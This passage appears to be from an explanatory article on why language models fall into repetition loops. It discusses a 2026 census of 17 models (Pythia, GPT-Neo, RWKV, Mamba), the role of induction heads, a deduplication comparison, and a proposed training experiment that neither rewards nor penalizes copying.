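The census, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, compares these architectures directly. He started each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, let it see only the last two tokens at each step, and counted how many runs ended in a single token repeated forever.

Four of the models have similar sizes and learned from the same text, the Pile:

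| Model | Architecture | Runs ending in one repeated token | Runs ending at the most common final token | Most common final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | 43.2% | 43.2% | newline |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | 5.2% | 46.4% | "side" |
| RWKV-4-169M | Recurrent | 0% | 47.4% | newline |
| Mamba-130M | State-space | 0% | 57.3% | "The" |

The difference held across model sizes. Between 36.5% and 80.2% of runs settled on one token in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, compared with at most 5.2% in GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion. Training text and model size therefore don't determine this behaviour on their own. Neither does the broad type of architecture, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, yet GPT-Neo behaves more like the recurrent models.

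The models often reached the same token but differed in whether they kept repeating it. In the two larger GPT-Neo models, more than half the runs ended at a newline, a larger share than in Pythia-160M, but almost none of those runs kept repeating it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the runs reach, and that some unidentified property of the model determines whether they keep repeating it.

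Induction heads could contribute to the second part even with only two tokens in view. If both tokens are newlines, the second follows an earlier copy of itself, so an induction head would attend to it and favour another newline. If the two tokens differ, the head has no match, so it couldn't have led the model to the newline in the first place. Pythia and GPT-Neo presumably both have induction heads, so the presence of these heads alone doesn't explain why only Pythia stays.

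Removing near-duplicate documents from the training data made little difference. Pythia-410M settled on one token in 45.8% of runs, compared with 42.7% for the version trained on the deduplicated Pile. This is a weak test of whether repeated data matters, because the second model made about one and a half passes through its smaller dataset and so saw much of the text twice.

The count leaves out longer cycles, so these figures don't show that GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba rarely loop. Vera Zúñiga stresses that nobody has established how his measure relates to repetition in generated text. The measure is also very sensitive to context, since adding nine tokens before the starting pair can move the result across most of its range.

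### Whether loops require induction heads

One-layer transformers, language models in their first training steps and recurrent networks all repeat themselves without the usual induction circuit. The strictest version of the copying hypothesis, that no loop can occur without induction heads, is therefore false.

By contrast, nobody has shown a trained transformer producing long verbatim loops after losing the ability to copy. The experiment that hid repeated words suggests that these loops usually depend on using earlier text. It doesn't establish whether the components responsible are induction heads in the strict sense, and the model that learned to copy from one position away shows that other components could have the same effect.

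A fairer training experiment would neither reward nor penalize copying. Researchers could count a token towards the loss only if the preceding token had not appeared earlier in the text. An induction head would then have nothing to match at any position that counted, so training would not push the model to develop the head or suppress it. But common words recur constantly, so in a text of 2,048 tokens the model would be trained only once on what follows "the". It might end up writing so poorly that researchers could learn little from its loops about those of ordinary models.
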